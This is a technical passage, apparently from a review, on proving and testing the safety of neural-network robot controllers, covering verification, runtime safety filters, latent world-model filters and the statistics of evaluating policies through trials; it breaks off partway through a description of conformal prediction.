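The largest system among the 2026 examples here is a simulated quadrotor with ten states. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains the quadrotor's controller and contraction metric together by including bounds on the contraction condition in the loss. The controller has about 2,900 parameters, and its training used no demonstrations or reward.

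Two mathematical techniques made the check feasible for ten states. The contraction condition concerns a 10-by-10 matrix, and bound propagation gives a range for each of its 100 entries. Trying every combination of extremes would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, but a known theorem on such matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The second technique rearranges the formula so that fewer quantities appear twice, since repeated quantities cause the same mismatch as in the tipping example. In a one-dimensional example where the condition requires a value of at most 0, the usual form gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the algebraically equivalent rearranged form gives exactly 0.

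The certified region is large, at 20 metres across in each direction with tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. However, the proof applies only while the quadrotor stays inside the region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that it does. Some of their simulated flights left the region and then returned. The paper includes a simple sufficient condition for staying inside. If the planned path is always at least a distance R from the edge, a quadrotor that starts within about 0.14R of the path will stay in the region. For a quadrotor hovering at the centre, the nearest edge is the tilt limit, 0.39 radians away, so the condition allows an initial position error of only about 5.5 cm. A more exact calculation could allow a larger error, but it requires finding shortest paths under the learned metric, which is difficult. The commands also have no limits, unlike those of a real quadrotor.

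A smaller system allowed a more complete proof. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, balanced a pendulum whose motor can barely hold it horizontal. Their certificate establishes dissipativity, which extends the Lyapunov condition to disturbances:

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ γ²d(k)² − ‖e(k)‖²

Here d is the disturbance, an unwanted torque, and e is the pendulum's deviation. Adding this up over time shows that the total squared deviation is at most γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus the starting value of V. They also proved that the pendulum never leaves the certified region.

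An LMI certified an area of 0.16 in the plane of angle and angular velocity. The trained controller's certified area was 12.5, which is 78 times as large. Most of this gain came from replacing the LMI with alpha-beta-CROWN, not from learning. When Junnarkar and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to check the original controller and certificate, the area was 8.2, or 51 times the LMI's. Training the certificate alone raised it to 10.8. The final area seems close to the largest that could be proved, because a search found counterexamples only beyond an area of 13.1. The performance bound is loose. With γ = 100, it allows the largest permitted torque to cause a typical deviation of 7.5, which is more than a full turn, so against large disturbances the useful result is that the pendulum stays in the region.

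| Work | System | Certified region | Time | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor, 10 states | 20 m across, tilt up to 22.5° | 11 minutes, including training | Trajectories converge while inside |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Pendulum, 2 states, plus 2 in the controller | Area of 12.5 | 32 minutes | Stays inside, with bounded effect of disturbances |
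| The same | The same, motor up to 25% too strong or weak | Area of 8.1 | 115 minutes | Stability for every such motor |
| Hu and colleagues | Magnetically levitated ball, 3 states | Within a box with an air gap of 7 ± 1.5 mm | – | Stability with limited voltage |

All four controllers were trained using the conditions they later had to satisfy. They are good evidence that engineers can build small networks that are provably stable or safe, but much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary imitation policy would satisfy the same conditions.

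### Repairing a proof after the surroundings change

A barrier certificate is valid for the obstacles its designer knew about. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do when a new obstacle appears. It uses policies trained by RL on four small simulated tasks, including a pendulum and a car that must climb a hill.

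Their program draws a box around the new obstacle and looks for a new certificate only inside that box. It first keeps the policy and changes only the last layer of the certificate network. The certificate is linear in that layer's weights, so its conditions on a grid of states become a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly and reliably. A slope-based margin, like the one for approximate MPC, extends the result to states between the grid points. If no solution exists, the program also adjusts the policy, and if that fails, it retrains both the policy and the certificate inside the box. Finally, it checks the crossings between old and new regions, because the robot could otherwise reach an unsafe state where two valid certificates meet.

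The method succeeded for all the obstacles. On the pendulum, the first repair took 932 seconds and the next two took under 90 seconds each, while retraining everything exceeded a two-hour limit every time. Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times where full retraining worked, but that covers only three cases, with speed-ups of about 3.5, 22 and 26. The repaired policies earned 16.2 per cent less reward than the original. On the pendulum, making the box 40 per cent larger than the default raised the repair time from 15 seconds to more than 14 minutes, and making it 40 per cent smaller caused the quick repair to fail.

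Even a 15-second repair is too slow if the robot will reach an obstacle in two seconds, so the method suits lasting changes, such as new equipment in a mine. The robot has to stop or keep away until the repair is finished. Lv and colleagues consider runtime protection more suitable for obstacles that come and go.

### Why larger networks and robots are hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof encodes a standard logic puzzle as a network, so a method that was fast for every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and no such method is known. The difficulty comes from ReLUs whose input can take either sign. Each has two modes, so 50 of them have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Networks trained for verification tend to avoid this worst case because they have few such ReLUs.

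For control, the number of states is often the more immediate limit. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of states, as the number of training samples does in the slope method for approximate MPC. Harapanahalli and colleagues avoided this by slicing only roll and pitch, which gave 100 boxes. But the number of matrix checks per box still doubles with every extra state. A humanoid with 30 joints has at least 60 states, so each box would need at least 2⁶⁰ checks, or about 10¹⁸.

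In the yearly ARCH competition, research groups run verification tools on shared problems. The neural control problems have included a quadrotor and an aeroplane with twelve states each, and the tools only have to bound a few seconds of their motion. A vision-language-action model with billions of parameters is about a million times larger than the controller of the ten-state quadrotor.

Hu and colleagues note that no algorithm can settle every verification question over an unbounded state space once the formulas contain sines or the smooth tanh units common in neural networks. Verifiers for these systems therefore work on bounded regions and to a finite precision. If a box becomes smaller than the set precision without passing the check, the verifier reports a possible violation, which may not be real.

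### Gaps between the proof and the robot

A verifier's proof applies to a model of the robot, which may be inaccurate. The rule u = −0.8x stabilises the tipping body only if its growth factor is below 1.8, and a proof that assumes a factor of 1.2 doesn't show that 1.2 is correct. The engineer can treat the uncertain number as another input and prove the condition for a whole range of values. Junnarkar and colleagues did this for their motor, and the total time rose from 32 to 115 minutes. Their pendulum proof also applies to a model that moves in straight-line steps of 10 milliseconds, which closely approximates the real motion.

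Hu and colleagues lack a complete model, so they estimate one from recordings. For the levitated ball, 50 measurements were enough because they assumed that only six known terms could appear in the equations, which left only the coefficients to find. If the measurements contain bounded errors, they look for a controller that works for every set of coefficients consistent with the data. Their method does not account for terms missing from the list, such as friction in a bearing.

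Some proofs also rest partly on samples. Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature of the loop near the equilibrium, the h in the example above, by taking the largest value over many sampled states. Junnarkar and colleagues use samples to find a box around the region they want to certify, and add a small margin. Both estimates are probably right, but no verifier checked them, so "proved" is slightly too strong a word for the results.

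Rounding is a smaller gap of the same kind. The mathematics uses exact numbers, while graphics processors often keep only about seven digits. A margin of 10⁻⁶ on a quantity near 1 is then fewer than ten rounding steps wide. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding can matter by constructing inputs that violated properties a verifier had supposedly proved for image classifiers. As a precaution, Calafiore and El Ghaoui round their certificate to a few digits and then check the rounded version again at higher precision. A designer can also require a margin well above the rounding error, which has little downside.

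Camera images raise a more basic problem, because nobody can write down which inputs the proof should cover. For the tipping body, they were "every lean between 0.5 and 1 cm". For a robot that handles cups, they would be something like "every image that shows a cup within reach", and no formula separates those images from the rest. A verifier can prove that the command barely changes when each pixel of a given photograph changes slightly, but this covers only images close to that photograph, and the command for the photograph itself may be wrong.

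In 2022 Sydney Katz and colleagues set out to verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network to generate an image of the runway from the aircraft's position and heading, and fed its output into the first. The combined network takes a few numbers as input instead of an image, so a verifier can check all their possible values. The proof covers only images the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others, for example on a wet runway.

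## Can a runtime safety filter make an unproven policy safe?

Engineers can limit what a camera-based policy does even if nobody can verify the policy itself. A runtime safety filter sits between the policy and the motors, checks every proposed command against a model of the robot, and replaces any command that could lead to a safety violation. The proof covers only the filter, so the policy can be any size and can come from imitation, RL or a human at the controls.

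### A trusted backup

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes an early version of this idea, the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system, and a monitor predicts where each command would take it. If a simple, verified backup controller could still recover from there, the monitor lets the command through, even if nobody can tell whether the command is good. Otherwise the backup takes over.

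Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. Engineers still have to prove that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that both run on time, and that the backup works despite the faults they have planned for.

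For the tipping body, the backup could be the LQR rule with corrections capped at 1 cm. It recovers from any lean up to 4.5 cm when disturbances stay within 0.1 cm. If the body leans 4 cm and the policy proposes no correction, the next lean could reach 4.9 cm, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup applies the full 1 cm. A correction of 0.4 cm would have been enough to keep the lean within 4.5 cm. Most modern filters therefore search for the safe command closest to the proposed one instead of switching controllers.

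### Three ways to find the safe commands

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set in advance by working backwards from failure. Suppose the lean must stay within 10 cm. Leans above 9.08 cm are unsafe because the worst disturbance can push the body past 10 cm at the next step despite a full correction. Leans above 8.32 cm are also unsafe because the same disturbance can push the body above 9.08 cm. As this calculation is repeated, the boundary of the safe set converges to 4.5 cm. For most robots, a computer has to do this on a grid of states. With 100 values per state variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion.

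A control barrier function avoids the grid. The engineer writes down a function b that is zero or positive at safe states (the opposite sign from the barrier certificates in the previous section) and limits how fast b may fall. Schoellig and colleagues give the condition for discrete time as

b(x(k+1)) − b(x(k)) ≥ −α(b(x(k)))

where α(b) is zero at b = 0, grows with b, and never exceeds b. The filter applies the command closest to the policy's that satisfies this condition.

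Suppose the lean x must not exceed 1 cm. Let b = 1 − x be the remaining distance, and let the body use up at most half of it per step. At x = 0.9 the remaining distance is 0.1, so the next lean may be at most 0.95. The policy outputs u = 0, which would give 1.08, so the filter changes the command to u = −0.13. If the filter must also cover disturbances of up to 0.1 cm, it has to target 0.85, and the command becomes −0.23. Without disturbances, a correction of 0.08 would be just enough to keep the body within the limit, but the halving rule corrects more to slow the body before it reaches the limit.

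A motor limited to 0.15 cm cannot deliver −0.23 cm. Even without disturbances, it could not hold the body at 1 cm, because the lean there grows by 0.2 cm per step. The function b = 1 − x is therefore not a valid barrier for this motor, and the filter's optimisation has no solution when the robot needs one. With the same disturbances, the largest lean this motor can hold is 0.25 cm, since 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.15. A barrier is valid only if the actuators can enforce it at every safe state. Finding a valid barrier for a nonlinear robot is hard, although a verifier can check a candidate offline.

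A predictive safety filter needs only a small terminal set in advance. At each step it looks for a plan that begins with the proposed command, respects every constraint and ends in the terminal set. If no such plan exists, it drops the first requirement and chooses the plan whose first command is closest to the proposed one. Suppose the body leans 3 cm, there are no disturbances, and the policy again proposes u = 0, which would give a lean of 3.6 cm. With a five-step plan, the filter changes the command to −0.40, because the four remaining steps can reach the terminal set only from a lean of 3.2 cm or less. With a ten-step plan, it leaves u = 0 unchanged. A safe plan is then guaranteed to exist at every later step, by the shifted-plan argument for MPC.

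| Filter | Work in advance | Work at each step | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The largest safe set, usually on a grid | Look up a stored value | Exponential in the number of states |
| Control barrier function | A valid barrier, usually with a smaller safe set | A one-step optimisation | Cheap to run, but barriers are hard to find |
| Predictive safety filter | A small terminal set | A plan over the whole horizon | Avoids the grid, but needs a fast solver |

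All three have robust versions that cover bounded disturbances, as the −0.23 does.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a bad policy safe without making it useful. The copy with slope −0.1 let the tipping body fall in under four seconds. With the barrier filter and no disturbances, the body's lean drifts up to 1 cm and stays there, so it neither falls nor returns to upright.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) shows the same problem in simulated parking with policies trained by RL. The policy proposes four trajectories, one to each of four parking spaces, and gives each a weight. An ordinary predictive filter follows the trajectory with the highest weight. When a wall blocked the side that trajectory led to, the car stopped in front of the wall and never parked in 50 runs, though it had no collisions.

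Their filter treats all four proposals together as a probability distribution over trajectories and looks for the most probable trajectory that satisfies the constraints, so the car can turn to another space without an explicit rule for switching. With the wall in place, it parked in 48 of 50 runs with a one-second plan and in all 50 with a two-second plan, again without collisions. Parking in any of the four spaces counted as success, which would be less satisfactory if the driver wanted a particular one. Each command took about 80 milliseconds to compute on a desktop computer, which leaves little spare time in a 100-millisecond control step. The filter also has no terminal set, so nothing guarantees that a safe plan will exist at the next step.

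### Corrections that lead away from the training data

A filter can also make an imitation policy's proposals worse, because each correction can take the robot further from the demonstrations, where the policy may perform less well. The poor copy learned from recordings with leans of up to 0.02 cm, and the filter holds the body at a lean 50 times as large.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured how a safety filter affected diffusion policies trained on 200 human demonstrations per task. They added a moving object to three simulated robot-arm tasks. Without a filter, the policies completed 91 per cent of runs on average. With a barrier filter that pushed the arm away from the object, they completed 4 per cent.

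Römer and colleagues' own filter changes only the arm's speed. It turns the policy's next series of commands into a path and checks, up to 1,000 times a second, whether the arm could still brake to a stop along that path before anything dangerous happened. If not, it starts braking. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so slowing or stopping the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs. Average success was 69 per cent when the arm had to stop before any contact and 72 per cent when gentle contact was allowed. With the safety check switched off, it was 70 per cent, so braking seems to have had little effect on success. Most of the drop from 91 per cent probably comes from how the system turns commands into paths.

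The safety proof assumes bounds on how fast nearby people and objects can move, on the errors in measuring them, and on how far the arm strays from its path. It also assumes that the robot is safe when it stops, which suits an arm on a table but not a walking robot, which could fall if it stopped mid-step.

Vision-language-action models have the same difficulty. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter on simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles. The filter kept the robot away from obstacles but gave it no route around them or back to its task. Adding waypoints for a detour raised the share of runs that avoided collision from 64.7 to 69.1 per cent, and the share that also completed the task from 47.2 to 49.7 per cent. These gains are small, and on one of the four groups of tasks the detours made both figures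 worse.

Both versions treat the barrier condition as a hard constraint, yet the robot still collided in almost a third of runs or more. The optimisation uses simplified obstacle shapes and motion, which evidently leave out some causes of collisions in the simulator. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints while the model generates its commands instead of correcting them afterwards. On the same benchmark, it reports 82.8 per cent collision avoidance and 81.6 per cent task success, a clear improvement but far from a guarantee.

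### Teaching the policy to need fewer corrections

If frequent corrections cause trouble, the policy could learn to respect the constraint itself. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train RL policies with a barrier filter in the loop. The filter replaces unsafe commands in simulation, and the reward penalises the policy whenever the filter has to act. They compared combinations of the two on a simulated point robot that had to cross a room with obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts:

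| Training | Success with the filter at runtime | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone performs badly without it, because the filter replaced unsafe commands during training and nothing in the reward discouraged them. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty during training raises success without a runtime filter by only 0.8 percentage points, or 4.1 points when the motion is noisy. However, the filter prevents violations during training.

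Yang and colleagues then took policies trained with both and ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a runtime filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and climbed stairs 30 cm high that a policy trained without the barrier failed to climb. One reason to leave out the filter is that noisy state estimates on a real humanoid can make the filter's corrections unreliable.

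Very little is guaranteed once the filter is removed. The paper's theorem covers a point that moves exactly at the commanded velocity with a safe controller active, and even then it allows small violations that shrink with the time step. This model leaves out the humanoid's legs and balance. The evidence that the humanoid is safe without the filter is its observed success, and the simulated point robot did about six percentage points better with the filter. Keeping the filter seems the better choice where the state estimate is good enough.

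*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) does something similar for imitation. It alternates training steps that improve task performance with steps that move the policy's outputs towards their nearest safe commands. The policy provably comes to satisfy the constraints on the training states, but this guarantee does not cover the states its own errors might produce.

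Another option is to make the correction the last layer of the network, so that it is always present. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* with a layer that moves any unsafe output onto the boundary of the allowed commands. In their first test, a network learned to imitate a simple controller that drives a simulated point straight towards its goal, even through obstacles. A network trained with only a penalty for unsafe outputs failed 2.67 per cent of the constraint checks, whereas the network with the correction layer failed none.

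Their network also learns how quickly the robot may approach a constraint. In the running example, this rate was one half per step. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the rate at a poor value, the robot never reached the goal under most of the methods, including their own. With the learned rate, the robot reached it and stayed closer to the original commands than under a standard filter with a well-chosen fixed rate. The method used only about 17 per cent less computing time than that filter. Someone must also supply a barrier that is valid under the motor limits, which is usually the hardest part.

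### Errors in the model and the state estimate

A filter's guarantee depends on its model, as an MPC's does. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that penalises constraint violations, as in MPC, and guides the robot back to states where the original filter works. This addition cannot bring the tipping body back upright once its lean exceeds 5 cm.

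An error in the state estimate can have the same effect. Suppose the true lean is 0.9 cm but the sensor reads 0.8. The barrier filter then requires a correction of only 0.06, and the next lean is 1.02 cm, which breaks the limit. If engineers know that the sensor is never off by more than 0.1 cm, they can design the filter to use the worst case, 0.9, and require a correction of 0.13. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) extends predictive filters to robots that measure only part of their state, which most earlier versions could not handle.

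A controller can estimate the model's error and cancel it instead of planning for every possible error. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, do this by wrapping an imitation policy in an adaptive controller. The policy is trained with TaSIL, which matches the expert's commands and how they change with the robot's state. The adaptive controller predicts the robot's motion from the model, attributes any difference from the measured motion to an unknown effect, and adds a command to oppose that effect.

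Under u = −0.7x, a steady push of 0.1 cm per step makes the tipping body settle at a lean of 0.2 cm. An adaptive layer can estimate the push after one step and add −0.1 to each command, which brings the body back to upright. But if the push changes direction at every step, cancelling the previous push doubles the effect of the next one. The adaptive layer therefore smooths its estimate with a low-pass filter so that it responds mainly to slow changes.

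Gahlawat and colleagues bound the average distance between the robot and the expert by the sum of two terms. The first term comes from copying error and shrinks with more demonstrations, but the second comes from disturbances and model error and does not. The proof requires that the expert's trajectories converge and that the unknown effects grow with the state no faster than known limits. In a simulation with four states, the imitation policy became unstable when they added unknown effects, while the layered controller stayed within a bounded distance of the expert. Unlike a safety filter's guarantee, this bound includes no constraint, so the robot avoids an obstacle only if the expert stays far enough away from it.

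### Filters that learn what failure looks like

A filter enforces only the constraints someone has written down. A collision filter, for example, does not prevent spills. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a paper about barrier filters for vision-language-action models, describes earlier work that adds constraints based on what objects are as well as where they are. But a spill is hard to define in an equation.

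Latent safety filters try to learn such constraints from examples. A world model, a network trained on recordings of the robot, compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how commands will change it. People label which recordings show failures. A second network learns which latent states lead to failure, much as reachability analysis works backwards from unsafe states. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied one such filter to a weak and a strong imitation policy, and the filter did not needlessly override the strong one.

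In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a real robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets and, without a filter, always spills them. The study separates successful runs from those in which the arm never lifts the bag, which is sensible because a filter that froze the arm would prevent every spill. Finding a safe command is also harder here because the filter must test many candidates, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of motions the arm can combine.

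These filters replace a written model with a learned one, so safety again depends on an unproven learned component. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that the filter acts too late if the world model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe commands. Its proposed remedy is to compare recent predictions with what happened, then assume the worst outcome within a margin based on the errors. This can make the filter more cautious after a series of bad predictions, but the first bad prediction may already have caused harm. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead trains the filter against deliberate disturbances to the world model's predictions and tests it with imitation and RL policies.

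No such margin helps if the sensors cannot detect the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that must lift a pan of wax before it overheats. With an ordinary camera, the filter failed to prevent burning in 85 per cent of trials, because the wax often melts visibly too late to give warning. With an infrared camera added, the robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials.

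*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new constraint while the robot is in use, by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. In a test on a real robot, the arm swept small objects across a table while trying to keep them out of the arrangement in the image. This method makes it much easier to add a forgotten constraint, but someone still has to think of the constraint.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation can have the same latent state if the network discards the detail that separates them. A filter that uses only the latent state must then block both or allow both. A proof about the latent state therefore does not apply to the robot unless someone also shows that the compression keeps everything relevant to safety, and nobody has a general way to show this for camera images.

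## How much can trials prove?

Trials avoid this difficulty because they need neither a model of the robot nor a description of the images its camera may receive. An engineer runs the finished policy many times and counts the failures. How much this proves depends on the number of trials, their results, and how closely the trials resemble the policy's later use.

### A record without failures

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 runs, this is

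0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

A policy that fails in at least 1 per cent of runs has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 independent runs without a failure. A clean record over 299 runs therefore bounds the failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, bounding the rate below p takes about 3/p clean runs, or about 3,000 for a bound of 0.1 per cent. If one run fails, a bound of 1 per cent takes 473 runs instead of 299.

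Hertneck and colleagues claimed with 99 per cent confidence that 99 per cent of runs succeed with their approximate MPC. Under this exact calculation, 459 runs without a failure are enough for such a claim, far fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a policy with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time, not that a policy that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good. If an engineer responds to each failed test by making a change that doesn't affect the failure rate and testing again, the policy gets another chance to pass by luck. After 14 attempts, a policy that fails in 1 per cent of runs has about an even chance of having passed.

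The trials must also resemble the later use. Suppose the tipping body starts within 0.01 cm of upright under the poor copy u = −0.1x, with random disturbances of up to 0.01 cm. In 40 steps, or 2.3 seconds, the lean cannot exceed 4.9 cm. If a lean of 5 cm counts as a failure, 300 runs of this length will all succeed. But the body falls in almost every run of 100 steps, which takes less than six seconds. The bound of 1 per cent is correct for 40-step runs but useless for predicting whether the robot will stand for longer.

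### What 45 successes in 50 mean

Most robot policies fail too often to get through a set of trials without a failure. If a policy succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, its observed success rate is 90 per cent, but the same result could easily occur with a different true rate. A 95 per cent confidence interval excludes the rates that fit the result poorly. Its lower end is the rate at which 45 or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 45 or fewer would. Here the interval runs from 78 to 97 per cent, so the policy might fail anywhere from once in 30 runs to more than once in five.

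For deployment, usually only the lower end of the confidence interval matters. If all 5 per cent of the allowed error is assigned to that end, the result supports a success rate of at least 80 per cent. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) compute a slightly tighter lower bound for imitation policies. They tested a diffusion policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, in two settings that differed from its training data. With unfamiliar objects of other colours on the table, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which supports a rate of at least 64 per cent. With another red object in view, it succeeded in only 4, and the bound fell to 3.5 per cent.

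In that test, the experimenters had guessed which setting would cause trouble. Such guesses often fail. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues changed the colours of objects or walls in five tasks. The changes seriously harmed performance in two tasks and had almost no effect in the other three, for no obvious reason. We can therefore infer little about a new setting from a bound for another, and Vincent and colleagues recommend testing directly in each new setting.

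They also bound the whole distribution of scores, because an acceptable average can hide some very bad runs. Suppose a robot is scored on how far from its target it leaves an object, and the distance exceeds 5 cm in 10 per cent of 50 trials. A standard inequality gives a margin of 17 percentage points, so with 95 per cent confidence at most 27 per cent of future runs will miss by more than 5 cm. The same margin holds for all other distances simultaneously.

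All these bounds assume that the trials are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The assumption fails if the light changes as the sun sets during testing, or if the experimenter stops as soon as the results look good. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down, before the first run, the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions.

### Telling two policies apart

Researchers more often want to know whether a new policy is better than an old one, which takes more trials because both results are uncertain. Suppose one policy succeeds in 90 per cent of trials and another in 95 per cent, so the second fails half as often. With 50 trials each, the worse policy will score higher about one time in eight, and the two will tie about one time in ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experimenter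 needs about 435 trials of each policy.

Starting with 50 trials and adding more if the result is unclear makes a false finding more likely with an ordinary test. If two policies are equally good and someone applies a 5 per cent test after each of ten equal batches, the chance of a false finding at some point is about 19 per cent.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test that lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of trials. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and a total probability of a false finding, say 5 per cent. A program spreads the 5 per cent evenly over the possible stopping times. For each stopping time, it calculates how likely two equally good policies are to produce each tally of successes. It then marks unlikely tallies as reasons to stop until it has used up the share of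 the 5 per cent available so far. The program does all this before the first trial, so the evaluator can look at the results as often as they like.

| Comparison on a real robot | Success rates | Trials per policy before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel: early and late versions of one policy | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill: unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
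| Putting a carrot on a plate: Octo with more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | Undecided after 100 |
| The same task: Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |

Octo and OpenVLA are publicly available robot models that follow verbal instructions. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if the rates observed in the last two rows were the true rates, the evaluator would need to allow for about 500 trials per policy. Robotics papers commonly report 10 to 60. An undecided test does not show that two policies are equal, and OpenVLA may well be better at this task.

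The towel-folding result is also relevant to the earlier discussion of copying error, because nobody could have predicted the gain in success from the training statistics alone. The late version's average squared error on held-out demonstrations was only 16 per cent lower than the early version's, yet it succeeded in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 56 per cent for the early version.

### Blinded trials at Toyota

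Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute took these problems more seriously than most in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025; published in *Science Robotics* in 2026). They define a large behaviour model as an imitation policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. They trained diffusion policies of this kind on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained them further on one task at a time, and compared them with policies trained only on the single task.

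The study included 50 real trials and usually 200 simulated ones for each combination of task, policy and test condition, for totals of 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The person resetting the robot did not know which policy would run next. For each starting arrangement, all the policies ran in random order, so that a change in the lighting would not favour one of them. The operator put every object back in its place with the help of a picture of the intended scene, laid over the live camera image. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of the real runs, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.3 per cent of those.

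For success rates, they used a sequential test that limits false findings to 5 per cent. They also released the trial outcomes in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), which describes the method as a sequential form of Barnard's exact test. The sequential form matters because Snyder and colleagues found that repeating the ordinary Barnard's test after each trial produces too many false findings.

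Across all tasks combined, the policies with broad training outperformed the single-task ones, both in simulation and on the real robot. The advantage grew when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks from the broad training, the broad policies were measurably better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the lighting, textures and camera positions were new. They also needed between a fifth and a third as much data to learn a new task. Without extra training on a single task, they had no consistent advantage.

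The average hid some odd failures. In simulation, one broadly trained policy turned a cup upside down in only 33.5 per cent of runs, well below the single-task policy's rate. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting pose. This failure did not appear when the lighting and textures were changed, so a test under only those conditions would have missed it.

The results compare particular trained networks. Training involves chance, so a second network trained on the same data might do better or worse, but repeating everything for several networks would have taken a lot of resources. The 5 per cent limit also applies to each task separately. If the policies were equally good on all 16 tasks, the chance of at least one false difference could reach 56 per cent, which is a good reason to rely mainly on the combined result. The absolute success rates are a poor guide to how reliable such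 robots are in general, because the team made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time.

On their project page, Barreiros and colleagues point out that 50 trials generally give a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Even in their own larger study, they could not distinguish between the policies on most individual tasks under normal conditions.

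### Adding simulated runs

Simulated trials cost far less than real ones, but a simulator may be wrong. In the Toyota study, two tasks had a higher success rate on the real robot than in simulation. For one of them, the reason seems to be the simulator's time limit, which cut off runs that a human operator would have let finish.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) corrects such errors with a method called prediction-powered inference. The evaluator chooses some test scenes at random, runs the real robot in each, and simulates the same scenes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

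real success rate ≈ simulated success rate + average of (real − simulated outcome) over the paired scenes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. It is then tested in 50 further scenes, once in simulation and once in reality, and succeeds in 39 of the simulated trials and 35 of the real ones. The real success rate in those scenes is 4/50, or 8 percentage points, lower than the simulated rate. Subtracting this difference from 80 per cent gives an estimated real success rate of 72 per cent.

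How much this helps depends on how often the simulator correctly predicts the real outcome of individual scenes. If the simulated and real outcomes differ in only six of the 50 pairs, the estimate is about as precise as one from 85 real trials. If they differ in 20, which is about what chance would produce, the estimate is less precise than one from the 50 real trials alone. A simulator with a constant bias is therefore still useful, but one with the right average success rate doesn't help if it fails in different scenes from the real robot. The real scenes must still come from the conditions in which people will use the robot, because the correction can only remove errors that appear in the pairs.

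### Conformal prediction

Another way to turn trials into a guarantee is conformal prediction, which predicts how badly the next run could go. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, apply it to a neural network that steers a simulated car past obstacles to a target. They say that formal verification tools would not cope with so many time steps, so they use trials instead. The procedure has four steps:

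1. Define a score for how badly a run violates the requirements. Here it adds up how far the car strays outside a safe box at each step and how far from the target it ends. A score of zero means a fully successful run.
2. Run the controller n times with random starts and disturbances, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a permitted error δ and take the score at rank (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up.
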